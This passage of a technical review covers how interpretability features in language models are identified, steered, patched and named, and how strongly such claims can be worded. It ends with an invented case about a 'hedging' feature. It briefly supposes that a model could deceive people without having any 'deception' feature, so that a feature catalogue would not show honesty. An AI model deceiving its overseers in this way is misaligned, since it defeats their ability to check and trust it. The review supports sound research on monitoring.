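| Concepts that change | Non-zero coordinates, true description | Non-zero coordinates, rival |
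|---|---|---|
| Language and gender | 2 | 2 |
| Gender and tense | 2 | 3 |
| Language and tense | 2 | 2 |
| Average, if equally common | 2 | 2.33 |

An SSAE that may use only two non-zero coordinates on average has to reject the rival. Joshi and colleagues prove that under the following assumptions only the order and scale of the directions remain open:

- Activations are linear in the concepts.
- The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than activations.
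- The changes in the data span all the varying concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged between them change all the others. If language and gender always changed together, mixing them would cost nothing.
- The amounts of change vary continuously. If language and gender always changed by opposite amounts, the rival's first coordinate would be zero for those pairs, and the rival could be the sparser description.

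The scale can be negative, so the sign stays open too, as in ICA.

The researchers have to depart from the theorem in practice. It sets the limit on sparsity at the true average number of changes, which nobody knows for real text. It also assumes that there are as many coordinates as varying concepts. Joshi and colleagues suggest making pairs by drawing any two texts from a dataset, but two random texts might differ in more concepts than the network has activations, which would violate that assumption.

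They trained SSAEs on the final layer of Gemma 2 2B and measured how well the learned coordinates correlated with concept labels, using the mean correlation coefficient:

| Dataset | SSAE | Gemma Scope SAE | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts, up to two change per pair | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
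| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies (Bias in Bios) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The SSAE did better than the SAE on every dataset, but its leads on refusal and biographies were smaller than the reported uncertainty in its scores. Its clearest lead was on correlated concepts, which are hard for SAEs, though each pair in that test changed only one concept, the easiest case for the theory.

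Joshi and colleagues also compared steering vectors with the change in activations on new pairs. A vector for "English to French" learned from words for occupations transferred well to words for household objects, while vectors from SAEs did no better than simple baselines. However, when they gave the SSAE more coordinates than there were varying concepts, steering accuracy rose even though its coordinates correlated much less with the concepts. Accurate steering is therefore poor evidence that each coordinate represents one concept.

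Mueller and colleagues measured the side effects of steering in the experiments with generated sentences, where most SAE features responded to only one concept. For each concept, they chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on it and set that feature to five times its highest value. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much every concept had changed. Their selectivity score is the change in the target concept divided by the total change in the unrelated ones. For example, if steering the feature chosen for tense changes tense by 2, sentiment by 1 and voice by 1, the score is 1.

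When the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training data, average selectivity was only 0.25 to 0.33 across three kinds of autoencoder and two language models. SSAEs did slightly better than the others, averaging 0.33 on Pythia-70M and 0.30 on Gemma 2 2B. The best single features scored between 0.74 and 1.21. At a score of 0.3, the unrelated concepts together change more than three times as much as the target. So amplifying a feature that correlates only with the past tense can still change sentiment. One possible reason is that the features that detect a concept in the input are not the ones that control it in the output.

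When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² between 0.93 and 1.00). They take this as evidence that the features act on separate subspaces, but separate subspaces don't make steering selective. If a "past tense" feature raises sentiment by 1 and a "positive" feature raises it by 2, steering with both raises it by 3, so the effects add even though the "past tense" feature has a side effect on sentiment.

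### Far outside the natural range

Setting a feature to five times its maximum puts the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, asked whether successful steering recreates a state that the model naturally uses. They tested function vectors, which come from averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They added each vector to prompts whose examples they had shuffled, so that "dog" might appear with the Spanish word for "cat". For comparison, they copied in activations from the correctly ordered prompt. The table gives each effect as a share of the gain from copying these activations at the chosen layer and every later one:

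| Intervention | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations at the chosen layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Steering vector shortened to the natural difference | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Other directions, as long as the full vector | 0.18 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.09 |

The steering vectors worked when they were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, but they did almost nothing at the same length as that difference. The vector's direction mattered in Llama, but in Qwen another task's vector did at least as well as the right one, so the effect was no reason to name the vector "past tense" in particular.

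Shih and colleagues studied one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. They also intervened only at the last token, so the natural state could be spread over other tokens or layers. Their results show that steering can work without recreating a natural state at the point of intervention, but not how often this happens.

The researchers also gave an example of stronger evidence, using models they fine-tuned to track a state that changes with each move in a sequence. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They flipped the model's internal representation of this bit at one token, leaving the text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When the next move was different, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit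 hadn't just pushed the model towards a fixed answer. A comparable test for "honesty" would check whether the same vector leads a model to admit ignorance on a question it can't answer and to state an unwelcome fact on one it can.

### Directions that create their own effect

Activation patching avoids oversized vectors by copying values from one run of the network into another. To patch along a single direction u of length 1, one changes only the component of the activations along u:

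h_B + (u·h_A − u·h_B) u,

where h_A comes from the run that supplies the value and h_B from the run that receives it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can mislead too. Their toy network turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The third activation carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

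Suppose we patch from input 5 into input 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that leaves out the third activation. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5. This happens because the patch uses the difference in the first activation to change the second, which is otherwise dormant. An analyst might name this direction "the input", although the unpatched network doesn't use it to carry the input.

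The dormant activation also shows why covariance can't reveal a null space. It never varies, so Venkatesh and Kurapath's method would classify it as inert, but the output is more sensitive to it than to either of the other two activations.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something away, and it has to predict that Mary receives it. They trained directions to transfer information about which name came first, once in the hidden activations of a feedforward layer and once in the residual stream. The score is the share of the model's preference for the right name that disappears, so above 100% the average preference is for the wrong name:

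| What they patched | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the feedforward layer, the full set of activations had no useful effect, but one direction within it seemed to account for almost half of the preference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. The direction in the residual stream kept its effect under the same test, and further experiments on the mechanism supported it.

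The feedforward layer has the kind of null space that Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument depends on. A matrix maps its 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so someone steering the hidden activations could add any vector from a space of at least 2,304 dimensions without changing the behaviour on any prompt. But Venkatesh and Kurapath steered the activations between layers, where such a space is not guaranteed.

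Other researchers dispute that these cases are illusions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the three activations would make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. But in a real network, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as the feedforward layer and the residual stream.

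In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that if the activations are divided into parts at right angles to one another and each part is patched separately, the effects add up to the effect of patching all the activations at once, at least for small changes. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the other parts together change the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, patching all the activations from input 5 into input 1 raises the output by 4. Patching only along (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) raises it by 8.3, while patching the directions at right angles to this one lowers it by 4.3. A method that searches for the largest effect would choose this direction, even though the resulting output of 9.3 corresponds to neither input.

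The usual method for learning such directions, distributed alignment search, often rewards larger effects in this way. On film reviews, it found a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B that moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole state. An effect larger than the patch's isn't stronger evidence for a name.

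### Maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search belongs to a wider approach called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm, such as "find the repeated name and answer with the other one", and looks for the places in the network that hold its variables. An alignment map translates the activations into these variables. If changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing its counterpart in the network, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm. The map is normally linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

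Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test is empty. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some invertible map aligns the two perfectly. The proof assumes that:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer preserves all information about the input.
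- Some setting of each layer's activations produces every possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Under these assumptions, the map can do the computation instead of the network. Because the activations still contain the whole input, a flexible map can compute any variable from them. After someone changes that variable, the map can translate the result back into activations that make the remaining layers give the required answer.

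The researchers confirmed this on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a similar task with two names. Nonlinear maps gave perfect or nearly perfect alignment even in models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. A linear map is therefore a more demanding test, but it relies on the linear representation hypothesis and would miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly.

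The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. In the experiments, the learned maps also worked on new examples, so memorising the training examples can't explain the result. Simpler maps became sufficient as the 410-million-parameter model trained, which suggests that the complexity of the map carries information about what the network has learned. But there is no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy. A researcher who uses a nonlinear map to find a variable and names that variable "honesty" should at least fit an equally complex map to the same network with random weights.

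## Deciding how much to claim for a name

A feature usually passes some of these tests and fails others. An analyst can still name it, but has to decide how much to claim with the name. "Honesty feature" can mean that somebody read ten texts on which the feature fired and found them honest. It can also mean that the network has one component for honesty and relies on it, a claim that needs far more evidence.

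### Four claims and their evidence

| What the name claims to describe | Evidence it needs | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| A handy summary of examples | Someone has read examples from the feature's whole range | "In these 40 passages, it fires on ..." |
| A stable pattern in the data | The feature returns after retraining, and the name predicts its firing on new text better than in a random control | "Fires on", "predicts" |
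| A variable the network uses | Changing the feature within its natural range changes the named behaviour, and other behaviour much less | "Affects", "contributes to" |
| The network's own unique unit for the concept | All of this, and tests that rule out rival features and rival names | "Represents", "is the network's concept of" |

The claims get stronger from top to bottom, but evidence for one doesn't always support those above it. For example, a feature from one SAE can change a model's behaviour but be missing from every retrained SAE. The analyst can then report what the feature's direction does, but not that it is a stable pattern.

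Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a finer scale with six levels. At the lowest, some decoder can extract information about the concept from the activations. At the highest, an explanation correctly predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to construct it. They too warn that the levels don't form a strict sequence. For example, it may be possible to read a feature's values accurately even though the data don't determine its direction.

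A failed test also supports only a limited claim. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a single activation encodes two yes/no concepts. The activation is 1 if only the first concept is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. If each concept is independently present on 1% of inputs, a simple nonlinear decoder recovers 99% of each concept's variance, but no linear probe can recover more than 50%. An analyst whose linear probe does badly should report only that result, without concluding that the network lacks the concept.

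Writers often choose verbs that are too strong for their evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* reports a pilot study of 185 claims from 50 papers, in which 53.5% of the claims had stronger wording than their methods supported. The studyTreats "activates on" and "predicts" as claims about correlation, and "causally affects" and "mediates" as claims about interventions. It reserves "represents" and "computes" for the strongest kind of claim, about what would have happened in the same case if the feature had been different.

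That figure is rough, because language models did most of the classifying. When seven models repeated the work with identical instructions, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%. Anyone who needs the word "encodes" should define it, because its meaning isn't settled even within the paper. The study classes it among the strongest verbs, but under the checklist at the end, a mere association is enough to use it.

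The same paper points out that a name depends on the inputs an analyst compares. "Honest answers, compared with lies in the same style" is therefore a better claim than "honesty".

Tatsat and Shater (2026) give a good example of narrow wording in *Beyond the Black Box*. They trained a probe on SAE features to predict whether an AI agent needs to call an external tool, such as a risk calculation, and then set the top features to zero to see whether the probe's prediction changed. They describe the result as evidence about their monitor, not about what makes the agent call the tool. To show what makes the agent call the tool, they would have to change the features while the agent generates its answer.

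### Are there true units to find?

Peng and colleagues, whose theory assumes a fixed list of atoms, are among those who expect better methods to find true units. They compare training larger SAEs to building larger particle accelerators, which reveal more of the fundamental particles. They also note that nearly all human languages have words for "I", "five", "knee", "river" and "red", which might suggest that efficient vocabularies have to converge. But people everywhere have knees and see rivers, so the shared words may come as much from shared surroundings as from efficiency. Peng and colleagues concede that their uniqueness theorem doesn't prove that atoms exist, and that its conclusion is so strong that it could even be a reason to doubt the assumptions.

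In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the search for a complete account of a network "ambitious" interpretability. This goal requires a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the whole computation consists of directions, each with a meaning a person could name. The weak form holds only that some concepts have directions. Templeton and colleagues examined a handful of features, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", with the similarly limited aim of showing that interpretable features exist. Even a thousand clear examples would not establish the strong form, because researchers tend to look for and publish the clear ones.

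There are also reasons to doubt the strong form. A network may have variables that have a definite role but needn't correspond to anything in the input. For example, a program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, and reading the inputs on which the counter is high wouldn't suggest a name for it.

Other knowledge may not be stored in any one place. A chess program can choose a move because a long search found better positions after it, even if no component represents those reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. Likewise, a model might deceive people without having a "deception" feature, so a catalogue of features without one would not show that the model is honest. These arguments don't weaken the evidence for individual features, but they count against any claim that a list of names is complete.

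Others see features as useful descriptions without assuming that any set is privileged. Paulo and Belrose drew this conclusion from the disagreement between seeds, and Leask and colleagues from the lack of a canonical dictionary size. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that usefulness depends on whether the user already knows the concept. In one evaluation they review, classifiers that used SAE features didn't beat those that used raw activations across 113 detection tasks. In another, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with an SAE.

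SAEs do better when the concept is unknown. If a researcher wants to learn what makes readers click on a headline, they can use an SAE to find concepts, perhaps "protests", whose features predict clicks. They can then mark which headlines mention protests and test whether those headlines get more clicks, without using the feature again. A feature that misses half of those headlines would be a poor detector, but it can still lead to a sound finding. The direct test catches false leads but not concepts the SAE missed, and it supports a claim about headlines, not about the network.

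Three of the five researchers behind this argument also wrote the theory of atoms. The two views are compatible because the argument is about what SAEs are good for, while the theory is about what networks contain.

Pragmatists go further and stop asking which units are the true ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a search for the one true algorithm, and argues instead for treating explanations as simplified models that help people predict and control a network. Tatsat and Shater made a pragmatic choice of this kind when they kept an SAE so that an auditor could see which named features had triggered a warning, even though a probe on raw activations predicted better than one on SAE features. Whether this helps the auditor depends on how good the names are, and a language model wrote them from the examples that activated each feature most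 strongly.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that pragmatists can't avoid identifiability, because success on a test supports wider use only if explanations that would fail in practice would also fail the test. How much the data must determine depends on the task. The paper suggests that a yes-or-no classifier can tolerate features mixed by a linear map, while steering needs the right block of features and editing a piece of knowledge needs the individual ones.

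### 45,543 explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests how far the usual criteria narrow down the explanations of a network. Its networks are small enough for a systematic search of the possibilities. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

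The researchers first looked for circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that give the right answers by themselves, and then interpreted the neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. Their second strategy was to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its variables when the neurons' values are changed. They tested only two algorithms this way but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

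One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is the number of its two inputs that are 1. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If we count only activations above 1.5, it computes AND. If the later neurons are consistent with either choice, the neuron could be named "at least one" or "both".

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had many explanations, with 3,209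 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

The totals count two circuits separately even if they differ by a single connection, so they don't show how many fundamentally different explanations there are. On the other hand, the search for circuit interpretations left out any that spread one gate over several neurons.

Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. Someone who wants to understand it needs stricter criteria, such as requiring the explanation to also account for the parts of the network left out of a circuit. The researchers doubt that preferring the simplest explanation will be enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different account. They also consider that uniqueness may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example,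 has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations that describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

The comparison with mechanics applies only to explanations that agree about every experiment. Two circuit explanations can give the same answers on all four inputs of XOR but predict different results when someone removes a neuron, and then an experiment can decide between them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised and only a magnet reveals the difference.

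### One behaviour, thousands of analyses

Nobody can list every explanation of a large network, but one can repeat the analysis with different settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this to test evidence that companies might submit under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale studied how GPT-2 Small predicts that Mary receives what John gives away, and varied seven choices:

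- the objective used to search for a circuit
- the way of disabling connections
- the altered prompts used for comparison
- the measure of how well a circuit works
- the threshold that sets its size
- the wording of the prompts
- the seed, which here selects the prompts

All the options came from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers mainly produce the behaviour and how many components are involved.

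Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 led to a statement. Two of those 7,561 picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, which attributes the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The second most common, which attributes it to few components, mainly in late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to submit only if nearly all defensible analyses lead to it, and the most common statement here would fail even if 80% were enough.

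No single choice explained the disagreement. Even with the most influential of the seven, the measure of how well a circuit works, held fixed, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Circuit size mattered more. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the network's 32,491 connections. By Mahale's counts, 84% of the statements that mention many components point to early layers, and 74% of those that mention few point to late layers. Some of the contradictions are only apparent, because identifying the ten most important connections is a different task from identifying the top 10,000.

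When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the share of pairs that disagreed about where in the network the behaviour comes from fell, but only to 27.1%. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time under the same conditions, so the analyses do find something.

The study covers one model and one task, and examines circuits rather than features. But a feature's name also depends on defensible choices, such as the SAE's size, the seed, the text and the explainer. An analyst could run 20 reasonable pipelines and report how many produced the same name.

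### An invented case

In this invented example, a company wants to know when its chat model is unsure of an answer. Its analysts train an SAE with 16,384 atoms on a middle layer. An explainer reads 40 passages on which feature 5107 fires and names the feature "uncertainty". So far, the analysts can claim only that the feature fires on expressions of uncertainty in these 40 passages.

**Agreement across seeds.** The analysts train nine more SAEs with new seeds. Seven have an atom that points in nearly the same direction and fires on mostly the same text, so the analysts can now write that the feature "usually returns". "Always" would be too strong, because with nine runs the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 40% to 97%. If only one SAE had contained a match, they would have to limit the claim to "in this SAE".

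The analysts also check whether the feature appears in SAEs of other sizes. It has a match in an SAE with 4,096 atoms, but in one with 65,536 atoms, the closest feature fires on only 75% of the same passages. Another feature covers most of the rest, which are polite requests such as "perhaps you could call back". The analysts now have to state the dictionary size. They also suspect that the original feature responds to hedging words such as "perhaps" and "might", whether or not the speaker is uncertain.

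**Precision and recall.** In 10,000 ordinary passages, the feature fires on 400. The analysts compare how well the two names predict where it fires:

| Name | Passages that fit the name | Of these, the feature fires on | Precision (share of fitting passages on which it fires) | Recall (share of its 400 firings that fit the name) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 900 | 300 | 33% | 75% |
| Hedging words | 460 | 368 | 80% | 92% |

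They then write 50 passages with hedging words but no uncertainty, and 50 that express uncertainty without hedging words (for example, "I have no idea"). The feature fires on 40 of the first set and 2 of the second. The analysts drop the name "uncertainty". The company can't use the feature as it had planned, because the feature usually wouldn't fire when the model's output plainly states that it doesn't know.

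In a balanced detection test, the name "hedging words" scores 95.5%. As a baseline, the analysts repeat the pipeline on 20 networks with random weights, taking the feature that the name fits best in every network, including the original. None of the random networks scores above 81%, which gives p = 1/21, or 0.048. But when they randomise everything except the trained embeddings, 6 of 20 networks score at least 95.5%, and p rises to 7/21, or 0.33. The original network does seem to have learned to group hedging words, but it may have done so in its embeddings, so the analysts can't claim that the later layers work out what counts as hedging.

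The researchers test whether the network uses the feature by setting it to a value that it often reaches by itself. This raises hedging by 1.0 standard deviations, politeness by 0.5, formality by 0.3 and answer length by 0.2, so the selectivity score is 1.0/(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 1. A random direction of the same length raises hedging by only 0.1. In ordinary conversations, switching the feature off lowers the share of answers with hedging words from 12% to 10%. "Contributes to hedging" is therefore a fair description, but "controls hedging" would claim too much, because the feature also affects other traits and most hedging continues without it.

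Three other features in the same layer have the same name, and discrimination scoring gives 0.58, close to guessing. The analysts can't call feature 5107 "the hedging feature". They write:

> Feature 5107, in an SAE with 16,384 atoms, is one of at least four features in this layer that fire on hedging words such as "perhaps" and "might". A similar feature appeared in seven of nine retrained SAEs. In ordinary text, feature 5107 fires on about 80% of passages with such words. Amplifying it within its usual range makes the model's output more hedged and more polite. The feature does not measure whether the model is uncertain.

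### Several names, or none

Suppose the rival name had been "softened tone", and the feature fired on 78% of the passages that fit it, compared with 80% for "hedging words". With about 460 passages for each name, chance could easily produce that difference. If the analysts also had no passages that fit only one name, they should report both names and describe the passages they would need to tell which fits better.

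Sometimes a feature is better left unnamed. If the feature had reappeared in only one of nine SAEs, and three explainers had given it unrelated names, the analysts should have reported its number and some passages from across its range of activations. They could still have used it in a detector tested on new text, because a detector's accuracy doesn't depend on the feature's name.

A feature can also be stable and affect behaviour consistently without matching any existing word. The analyst can then invent a term and define it with examples that activate the feature and similar ones that don't.
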